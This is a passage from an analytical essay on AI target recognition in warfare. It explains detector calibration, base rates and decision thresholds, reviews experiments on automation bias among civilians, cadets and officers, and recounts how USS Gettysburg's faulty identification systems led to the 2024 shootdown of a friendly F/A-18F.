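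The most recent evidence comes from a large Pentagon effort, begun in 2023, to collect pictures of Chinese vessels. By the summer of 2025 the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data.

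### Recognition on board a drone

Armed forces have a strong reason to put the recogniser on the drone itself, because jamming can cut the drone's radio link to the person identifying targets. Many drones in Ukraine now avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Planners don't expect cables to work in a war over Taiwan, so they want drones that can finish the flight without an operator.

Software can keep a drone following a target after the pilot's signal fails without recognising what the target is. The pilot picks the target on the screen before the signal fails, and the software then only has to find the same patch of pixels in each new frame. It would follow a bus as well as a tank, because the pilot has done the identifying. This tracking is easy to mistake for recognition, in which the software works out what the object is, but a drone that can track a target may be nowhere near able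 to recognise one.

Manson said in March 2026 that a drone that flies to a target, identifies it and releases a weapon by itself needs much harder technology than the drones now in use in Ukraine. She reported that target recognition on the American drones under development had not succeeded. Developers had adapted Maven algorithms that searched satellite images for objects such as tanks to run on a drone and look for Chinese ships, which changed both the viewing angle and the objects. Fitting the software to many kinds of drone was difficult, and the algorithms never arrived on time. The CIA took early versions of two American designs, an aerial drone and an armed jet ski, to the Ukraine region to test the software, but Manson gave no recognition rates.

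### What a score of 90 percent means

A label of "launcher, 90 percent" means a nine-in-ten chance that the object is a launcher only if the detector's scores are calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the outputs scored 90 percent are right. Most people would read the label as a nine-in-ten chance without knowing whether this holds. Engineers check calibration by grouping outputs with similar scores and counting how many are right. If 1,000 boxes scored about 90 percent, the detector is calibrated at that level if 900 of them held launchers, and overconfident if only 700 did.

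Calibration and accuracy are different properties. If 30 percent of the vehicles in an area are launchers, a detector that gives every vehicle a 30 percent chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't tell launchers from other vehicles. An overconfident detector may still rank vehicles very well, and engineers can often correct its scores without retraining it. One common method divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. Halving the earlier scores of 6, 2 and 1 lowers the launcher's percentage from 98 to 82 and leaves it in first place. Engineers choose the constant that makes the percentages best match how often the detector is right on a set of test pictures, so the correction is only reliable for similar pictures.

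An unfamiliar object can get a very high confidence score, partly because of the softmax formula. If the training pictures contained no combine harvesters, a harvester might get raw scores of 3 for launcher, −1 for tanker and −2 for bus. All three are lower than the real launcher's scores, which might have been a sign that none of the classes fits. But softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, and these are the same as before, so the recogniser also labels the harvester a launcher at 98 percent. That number measures how much more the object resembles a launcher than a tanker or a bus, not whether it is any of the three.

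Designers can add a class for "none of these", or score each class separately so that the percentages need not add up to 100. Both changes help, but the training pictures can include only some of the things that are not launchers, and a harvester may look unlike all of them. Separate tests for unfamiliar pictures also miss some. An analyst who sees a score of 98 can't tell from the number alone whether the picture shows a launcher or a harvester, which is a problem for the display's designer.

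### Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

Even on familiar pictures, a very good detector can be wrong most of the times that it reports a target. This happens when real targets are rare. Call the detection rate s, the share of real targets that the system labels as targets. The false-alarm rate f is the share of non-targets that it labels as targets, and the base rate b is the share of all observed objects that are real targets. Correctly labelled targets then make up s·b of everything observed, and wrongly labelled non-targets make up f·(1 − b). Precision, the share of target labels that are correct, is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

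precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The Defense Science Board, as cited by Brookings, counted 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each sortie and each attack is treated as one object, the base rate b is 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02 percent. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical system that detects 99 percent of missiles, with three different false-alarm rates. None of these rates is Patriot's.

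| False-alarm rate | Missiles labelled as missiles | Aircraft labelled as missiles | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 8.9 | 41 | 18 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68 percent |
| 0.0002 percent | 8.9 | 0.08 | 99 percent |

Because aircraft far outnumber missiles, more than four in five of a system's missile labels would be wrong even if it mistook only one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. Catching all nine missiles would raise precision, the share of missile labels that are correct, only from 17.9 to 18.0 percent. Nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering the false-alarm rate, and a very low rate is hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident that it was no higher than 0.0002 percent, testers would need the system to classify about 1.5 million aircraft without a false alarm.

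The calculation leaves out several things. One flight could pass several batteries and produce several tracks, and many flights never came near a battery. The 41,000 figure excludes false tracks that correspond to no aircraft, as the one near Karbala may have been. The formula also applies one false-alarm rate to every aircraft, although a jet with a dead transponder descending towards a battery was surely much more likely to be labelled a missile than one flying away. Errors also cluster, like the fifteen false missiles on one battery's screens. The base rate changes from hour to hour, so a missile label is far more likely to be correct just after another sensor has detected a launch than on a quiet night when friendly jets are coming home.

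Base rates also explain why people in the field have told Manson that the US could tolerate more recognition errors in a sea battle than in a city. If civilian ships have had time to leave, nearly everything in the area belongs to the enemy. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of targets and wrongly labels 5 percent of everything else as targets. Where 80 percent of the vessels are enemy warships, about 99 percent of its target labels are right. In a city where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, fewer than 2 percent of the same detector's target labels are right. The argument for the sea is sound, but it depends on the civilians having left. Such a system would greatly endanger a few fishing crews who never heard the warning, as well as friendly ships.

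A change in the base rate can also make a calibrated score misleading. Suppose half of the vehicles in the test pictures were launchers, and a score of 90 was right 90 percent of the time. The odds of a launcher were even before the detector ran and 9 to 1 afterwards, so a score of 90 multiplies the odds by nine. In a city where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 999. The same score raises them to 9 to 999, which is a probability of less than 1 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in a war they will often have to guess it.

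This is one reason to be careful with results from exercises. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Scarlet Dragon exercises start with basic simulations and work up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. That is a sensible way to find faults in the process, but a firing range probably has far fewer buses, tractors and water tankers per target than a town, so precision is likely to be higher on the range than in use.

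### How sure to be before firing

A commander with a label of known precision still has to decide whether it is good enough to act on. Let p be the probability that the target is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F, because the harm comes about only if the target is not real. Holding fire has an expected cost of p·M. Firing is the better choice when (1 − p)·F is smaller than p·M, which rearranges to:

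p > F / (F + M)

The commander should engage only if the probability of a real target exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90 percent.

The rule can also favour firing on poor evidence. Suppose that a missile would kill 30 soldiers at a battery, that a wrong shot would kill the two people in a jet, and that the crew counts only those deaths. The threshold for firing is then 2/32, or about 6 percent, so a crew following the rule would fire on a label with a precision of 18 percent, even though such labels are usually wrong.

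That result depends on assumptions that a real crew should question. M should include only the harm that firing would prevent, because some missiles would miss the battery anyway and some interceptors would fail to stop them. F should include the later effects of killing allies, such as the loss of their trust. More importantly, the rule allows only two choices, but the crew can often wait or check instead. Waiting may be better than either choice, as it probably would have been with the Tornado, if the crew can survive the delay and a few more seconds of tracking or a call to another unit would probably settle the question.

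The rule also requires the real probability, which accounts for the base rate, rather than the score on the screen. A crew that treated the harvester's 98 percent score as the real probability would conclude that firing was justified almost regardless of the harm a mistaken strike would do.

Planned strikes usually call for a higher threshold than self-defence. A miss does less harm, because analysts may find an escaped launcher again tomorrow, while a wrongly labelled building may be full of people. If the mistaken strike is 50 times as bad as the miss, the threshold is 98 percent. Commanders can also raise the threshold for defence by changing what is at risk. Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA whose argument Brookings reports, suggests exposing uncrewed systems to more danger so that they can wait or move closer to see whether a threat is real. Losing a drone is much less serious than losing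 a crew, so M is lower and the evidence has to be better before anyone fires.

The US Army in effect sets different thresholds for different labels. According to Brookings, seventeen years after the Tornado shootdown, the Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. It noted that crews typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This roughly fits the rule, since a missed missile can do great harm and crews have little time to check. But crews choose the procedure by the label, which may be wrong. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the stricter procedure for aircraft would not have protected it.

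## When people follow wrong advice and when they reject right advice: the experiments

Accident investigations can't show how often people follow a machine's wrong advice, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator notices the mistake and holds fire. Experiments can, because the researchers know the right answer and control whether the advice is correct. But experiments are less realistic, since most participants have been civilians or students and nobody died from their mistakes.

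### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to compare wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape, then practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the first five of ten test rounds, they had 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the last five, they had 7 seconds and could not see one of the three features at all.

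After the first answer, most rounds brought advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The description said that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing both. The participant could then keep the answer or change it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was about as accurate as a coin toss, but the description did not hint at this. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Some of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, so the figure measures how much the advice influenced participants, not how often it misled them.

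In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also looked at right and wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide.

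### How often people follow wrong advice

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed answer to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0 percent) | 20 (3.9 percent) |
| Did not change answer to match right advice | 718 (45.1 percent) | 229 (44.4 percent) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2 percent | 8.3 percent |

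Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all the rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. For the last row, Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model only to rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The percentages in that row are roughly twice as high because they exclude the rounds with right advice, and they are more useful for predicting what an operator will do with a wrong label.

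Even these figures don't count a participant as following wrong advice if they started with the wrong answer and the AI confirmed it, because they had no reason to switch. In a real command post, that false confirmation could be as harmful as advice that changes a right answer to a wrong one.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference in two experiments, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults online. Participants played the operator of an armed drone and saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether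 to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications and the online adults 67.3 percent. The students' first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. The online adults' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. Both groups changed their answers even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes and they had seen pictures of civilians, including children, meant to make them take the task seriously. People who had first seen a civilian target were less willing to change their minds than people who had seen an enemy. When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement carried no information.

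These results differ from the West Point study's partly because the studies counted different rounds. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the adviser disagreed with the participant, while the 18.2 percent for civilians also includes rounds in which the wrong advice matched the participant's own wrong answer. The tasks also differed. Participants with the aircraft guide could check the advice against it, while those trying to recall a symbol they had just seen had only their memory. Participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been much more confident in them than those who changed theirs.

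Those who gave way may not have been foolish. Suppose a student who is right 72 percent of the time believes that the robot is right 80 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the robot is right is 0.80 × 0.28, or 22.4 percent, and the chance that only the student is right is 0.20 × 0.72, or 14.4 percent. The robot would therefore be right in 61 percent of disagreements, and the student should side with it. If the robot's answers are actually random, the student is right in 72 percent of disagreements and should ignore it.

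The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They were wrong to believe in its ability, but they had little chance to discover this because nobody in either experiment learned whether an answer had been right. Real analysts may also never learn whether a target was labelled correctly. But they usually know more about their systems than these participants did about the robot, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the experimental task does not resemble real military procedures.

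### What counts as rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues report that civilians rejected right advice in 45.1 percent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 percent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept right advice, and that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

Both conclusions depend on a doubtful count. The researchers describe their analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and about 45 percent of those rounds included AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The table therefore seems to include every round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. Since the researchers defined following advice as changing one's answer, a participant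 who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would probably count as having rejected right advice.

If the advice was right in half of the 1,592 civilian rounds, the 718 supposed rejections make up 90 percent of the rounds with right advice, which is hard to believe unless many of those people already agreed with the AI. Practice scores allow a rough correction. During practice, civilians were right 52 percent of the time and cadets 77 percent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, civilians who were wrong kept their answer against right advice about 80 percent of the time, and cadets who were wrong did so about half of the time. But the test was harder than the practice. If cadets' first answers were right only 65 percent of the time, the rate at which they wrongly kept their answer rises to about two thirds. The experiment therefore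 doesn't show whether cadets are also better than civilians at accepting right advice.

Even a perfect count would leave a second problem. A cadet who is right 77 percent of the time does best to ignore an adviser that is no better than a coin toss, and she will then reject right advice whenever her own answer is wrong. She does so because she is following a good policy, not because she is averse to the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. To find out how often people wrongly reject a machine, researchers need one that is better than the people it advises. Aversion can kill, and they cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988 rejected their system's correct data about an Iranian airliner.

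### Who follows the machine

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. This would fit the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned something about a subject tend to overrate their understanding of it. The researchers scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

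The fall at the upper end is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The switching rate is also an awkward measure of good judgment, because a novice who ignores all advice and an expert who ignores only bad advice can have the same low rate. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice, and from their switches from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Only about half of these switches were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

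People also took some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. This is roughly what calibrated trust requires, since people who can't do the task have more to gain from help.

The cadets knew more about AI than the young civilians and were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians leaned clearly the other way. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, while the description hardly affected the civilians. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is a good habit if the description is true, but it didn't help in the experiment because the "tested" adviser was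 right no more often than the other one.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching explains the cadets' better results, although they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that many of the civilians were close to guessing, so they had little reason to defend their first answer. They scored only 52 percent in practice on a question with two possible answers. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. In the same model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that background matters, although the model tested only for a straight-line effect, not a curved one.

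The two groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not changed much either. But chatbots spread widely in that time, and a cadet who had seen one cite a source that didn't exist may have learned more from that about confident machine errors than from lectures. Testing young civilians again now would help separate the two explanations.

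The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 the researchers contacted, and none was a serving operator. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment couldn't detect errors of omission, such as failing to notice a target that the machine had missed.

Job experience does not reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical study that draws on experiments in several professions, reports that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI. In a 1998 study of pilots, however, experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. The cadets' results are therefore a poor guide to how an officer with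 twenty years of service would behave.

### Is a machine more persuasive than a person?

The term "automation bias" suggests that people defer to a machine when they would have questioned a person or a printed page. The classic evidence is a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire. Some had an automated checklist with a wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning, and three quarters of them followed it. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

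Klingbeil and colleagues found in 2024 that labeling advice as coming from an AI strongly affected whether people followed it. Participants studied a stranger's record, then chose whether to cooperate with the stranger in a game. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated when they had no advice, compared with 44 percent when an AI supposedly advised them to cooperate. The same advice had no significant effect when it supposedly came from a human expert.

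Evidence from tasks closer to targeting is weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's large sample, participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI, perhaps because they assumed that a partly trained algorithm was still better than a partly trained analyst. Neither the cadets nor the young civilians distinguished significantly between the AI and the human.

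*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) also found almost no difference between robot and human advisers, after participants had spent much longer with them. Sixty-two US military cadets worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. Each cadet then had to choose, on a five-point scale, how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, and so did ten of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

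The question had no right answer, so these changes show influence rather than error. Every cadet also received advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. Still, the near-identical rates suggest that much of what is called automation bias may be ordinary deference to any adviser who seems competent. Holbrook and colleagues varied the machine and also found little difference. A robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. Participants reversed 65.1 percent of identifications when a plain device showed its opinion as text, and 67.9 percent when the adviser was a humanoid that talked and gestured.

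### What officers say they trust

Studies of serving officers have more often surveyed their trust in AI than tested their reliance on it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an invented military AI system, which varied randomly in features such as purpose, precision, autonomy and expected casualties, and rated their trust in it.

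On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths mattered most, and trust fell to 0.47 for systems that put the most civilians at risk. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. In an earlier summary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a near-equal enemy.

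These preferences are sensible, and they suggest that officers don't accept whatever a machine tells them. But the officers were rating a written description that gave the system's precision. Operators rarely have that figure for the conditions they face, and precision changes with the base rate. Attitudes may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the West Point study, people's views of AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice, so an officer who reports being sceptical could still defer to a system when using it.

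### Why a more accurate aid can let more errors through

Experiments in which advice is right half of the time can't show what happens when people get used to an accurate machine. On that question, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of high accuracy and steady accuracy, and either might make people less watchful.

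The likely reason is that checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake. Each check that finds none makes the next one seem less worthwhile, so when the machine does make a mistake, the operator is out of practice and not looking for it. In the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president tested the system and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues, who recount this in their 2024 study of automation bias, also cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, including possibly worse ones. A military unit could make the same mistake when it replaces a familiar system or takes it to new terrain.

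Improving a machine's accuracy can increase the number of unnoticed errors if the person checking it becomes less vigilant by a large enough margin. The share of cases with an unnoticed error is e × m, where e is the share of cases the machine gets wrong and m is the share of those errors the person misses. Suppose a machine gets 10 cases out of 100 wrong and a watchful analyst misses a fifth of the errors, so 2 go unnoticed. If an upgrade cuts the machine's errors to 4 but the analyst relaxes and misses three quarters of them, 3 go unnoticed.

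This effect is limited because the analyst can't miss more errors than the machine makes. An upgrade that cut the machine's errors below 2 in 100 would improve the result even if the analyst stopped checking. The danger is greatest when a machine is good enough to make people relax but not good enough to work without them. Accuracy measured in easy conditions can also be misleading. If the upgraded machine's error rate rises from 4 to 20 percent in fog and the analyst still misses three quarters of the errors, 15 errors get through in every 100 cases.

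### Why a team can do worse than its better member

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of many earlier studies to test whether a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. According to Lushenko's summary, such teams produced worse outcomes than the better of the two working alone.

A simple case shows why this is so hard to avoid. Suppose there are only two possible labels, a machine labels 90 percent of vehicles correctly, an analyst labels 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on the right label for 72 percent of vehicles and on the wrong one for 2 percent. They will disagree on the other 26 percent, with the machine right on 18 percent and the analyst on 8 percent. An analyst who always accepts the machine's label will be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for one who settles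 disagreements by tossing a coin. To beat the machine, the analyst has to pick the right label in more than 69 percent of the disagreements.

The possible gain is large, since an analyst who always picked the right side would reach 98 percent. But she has to know which cases the machine gets wrong, and experts often don't. In a 2025 experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathologists estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases the pathologists gave up their own assessment for the AI's, which made their estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. Time pressure made the errors from harmful changes larger, but it did not make such changes more frequent.

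You can't tell from an average over many kinds of task whether a particular team will fail. An analyst who can call up a second sensor has information the machine lacks, so her chance of picking the right side may be well above 69 percent, but it probably isn't if she has only the same picture and less time.

### Is "automation bias" the right diagnosis?

Calling an error a bias implies that the person reasoned badly, and some of these experiments don't show that. Jovchevski and colleagues try to define automation bias more exactly by separating two failures. In weak automation bias, which they regard as close to negligence, a person follows the machine without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway, because they give its output more authority than their own judgment.

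A sceptic can object that the strong form may be very rare, because only someone who is confident that the machine is wrong and still obeys it is biased. Someone who is unsure of their own answer and has seen the machine do well before is being reasonable when they defer to it. The pathologists' experiment did not control for their confidence, so some of those who deferred may have had good reason to.

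Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people overtrust a machine whenever they rely on it more than its performance warrants, even if they do so out of self-doubt. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't sure, and an AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. He is biased despite his low confidence, because he knew of a specific reason to doubt the machine in this case. They also cite the cooperation game, in which people followed an AI even when it contradicted both the stranger's record and their own assessment of that record.

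The loan officer example is the stronger part of the reply. A military equivalent would be an analyst who knows that a recogniser learned mostly from desert pictures but accepts its label in the snow because it worked well in the desert. The other part is weaker, because one bad outcome doesn't show that trust was misplaced. Someone who defers to a machine that is right 95 percent of the time will still be wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and deferring may have been the best policy in all of them. Jovchevski and colleagues count the pathologists' 38 harmful changes as automation bias, but the same readiness to defer also produced the 29 helpful ones, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance. To show bias, researchers need to compare people's overall policy with a better one that those people could have followed using what they knew.

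The definition also requires that someone with the operator's training could have found contrary evidence with reasonable effort. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the workload made checking impossible, the error isn't automation bias, and responsibility shifts towards whoever set the workload. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 are therefore a poor example, since they were cut off from nearly every source that could have contradicted the label. The operators in the F/A-18 case fit the weak form much better, because they had information identifying the jets as friendly and weren't monitoring it.

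Weak and strong bias are harder to tell apart when the operator had the evidence on the screen. The remedies would differ, since an operator who never looked needs a reason to look, while one who looked and still deferred needs to know when the machine is unreliable. A person's final answer doesn't show whether they gave the contrary information too little weight or barely took it in, and a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found little evidence on which of these happens when people follow wrong advice.

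## When a system does not show its own faults: USS Gettysburg and USS John S. McCain

In the experiments on wrong advice, the equipment that delivered the advice always worked. On a warship, equipment can break down and the display may look the same, so an operator can reason carefully from the screen and still be wrong. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet while its watch team wrongly believed that its identification systems were working. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain wrongly believed that their steering had failed, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed.

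### How a display can mislead

Suppose a ship's screen puts a mark beside every aircraft that answers an IFF query. An aircraft may have no mark because it did not answer, or because the ship's own equipment lost its reply. The two cases look identical on the screen, but the missing mark is strong evidence only in the first.

A missile never replies to an identification query. If only 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to show a reply, a missing reply is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so it multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If a fault on the ship loses half of all friendly replies, a missing reply only doubles those odds. Suppose a contact was 20 times as likely to be a returning jet as a missile before the query. With sound equipment, a missing reply raises the probability of a missile from 5 percent to 83 percent. With the faulty equipment, it raises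 the probability to only 9 percent. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will reason as if the equipment were sound.

Old data can also look current. Many systems keep the last known position on the screen when updates stop, which makes sense for a gap of a second or two, because otherwise symbols would keep vanishing. But a jet flying at 300 knots covers about 4.6 kilometres in 30 seconds. Unless the display shows how old the data is, the operator can't tell whether the symbol marks where the jet is now or where it was half a minute ago.

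The third problem is mode confusion. A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input or command, and mode confusion means acting as if a different mode were active. Even if everything on the display is correct, the operator's next action will do something unintended. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready near Karbala probably made this mistake.

### The Gettysburg's identification systems

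Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit, and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship's Aegis system was one of the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

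The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 but blacked out much of it. It was the most heavily redacted of four reports on the carrier group's accidents published the same day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

The ship had three main electronic ways to recognise a friendly jet. Its IFF equipment could query the jet in Mode 5, an encrypted mode. Link 16, a data link that American ships and aircraft share, carries each aircraft's reports of its own position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. All three had known problems when the ship deployed to the region, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, which Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, based on the redacted report.

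IFF seems to have been the least reliable. The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. The investigators' list of symptoms, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, includes "stale IFF video", Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display, and IFF data that did not match CEC's tracks. An operator could mistake a stale reply for a current one, or think an aircraft had not replied when the display had failed to show its reply.

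These faults came and went, which probably made them harder to manage than a complete breakdown. If IFF had been down all week, everyone on board would have known to ignore it. It failed five times in the last five hours, the crew reset it each time, and nobody reported this up the chain of command. The strike group's standing orders required every American unit to have fully working IFF, but the staff on the carrier didn't know the Gettysburg's was failing.

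### How two returning jets became missiles

The Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the strike group, while officers on the carrier controlled the fighters. This arrangement needs close coordination, which the ship had had little practice at. It had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. Air wing staff could not recall anyone representing the ship's air-defence command at the rehearsal for that night's strike on Yemen. According to Shukla, the crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but not the plan for the defending fighters or the ranges at which to hand over control.

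Link 16 then went down on the Gettysburg from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC, Air Force Times reports, leaving the ship without part of its shared picture. During those hours the carrier launched its strike, the Houthis retaliated with missiles and drones sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The Gettysburg's crew knew little about the original plan, and the change surprised the captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

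By 21:51 all the strike aircraft were back on the carrier, but some defending fighters, the refuelling jets and a radar aircraft were still in the air. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so any aircraft approaching the carrier looked suspicious.

While the last jets were returning, the watch changed in the ship's combat information center, where the crew tracks aircraft and controls the weapons. The new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Their screens showed the jets as unknown contacts, although the investigators found "multiple data points" indicating that they were friendly. The investigators also described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. In the 2003 Tornado shootdown, the aircrew probably did not know that their transponder had failed, whereas here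 the people deciding whether to fire did not know about a fault in their own ship.

The radar picture was poor too. The Gettysburg's helicopter was coming in to land, so the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. At 23:23 the Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks. A jet on its landing approach flies low and steadily towards the carrier, much as an anti-ship missile might. The first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and the second was at 5,000 feet, five nautical miles behind.

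The ship's crew took both for anti-ship cruise missiles. Within about two minutes of detecting them, the crew fired at the first in what they regarded as self-defence, and about 40 seconds later at the second. Nobody had warned the helicopter crew. The flash of the first launch flooded their night-vision goggles, and the helicopter was still close by when the ship launched the second missile.

The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so people on the carrier knew what it was. The strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what the display had earlier shown as a cruise missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the investigators found that the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order anyone to hold or cease fire. TWZ adds that some calls to cease fire went unheard or unheeded.

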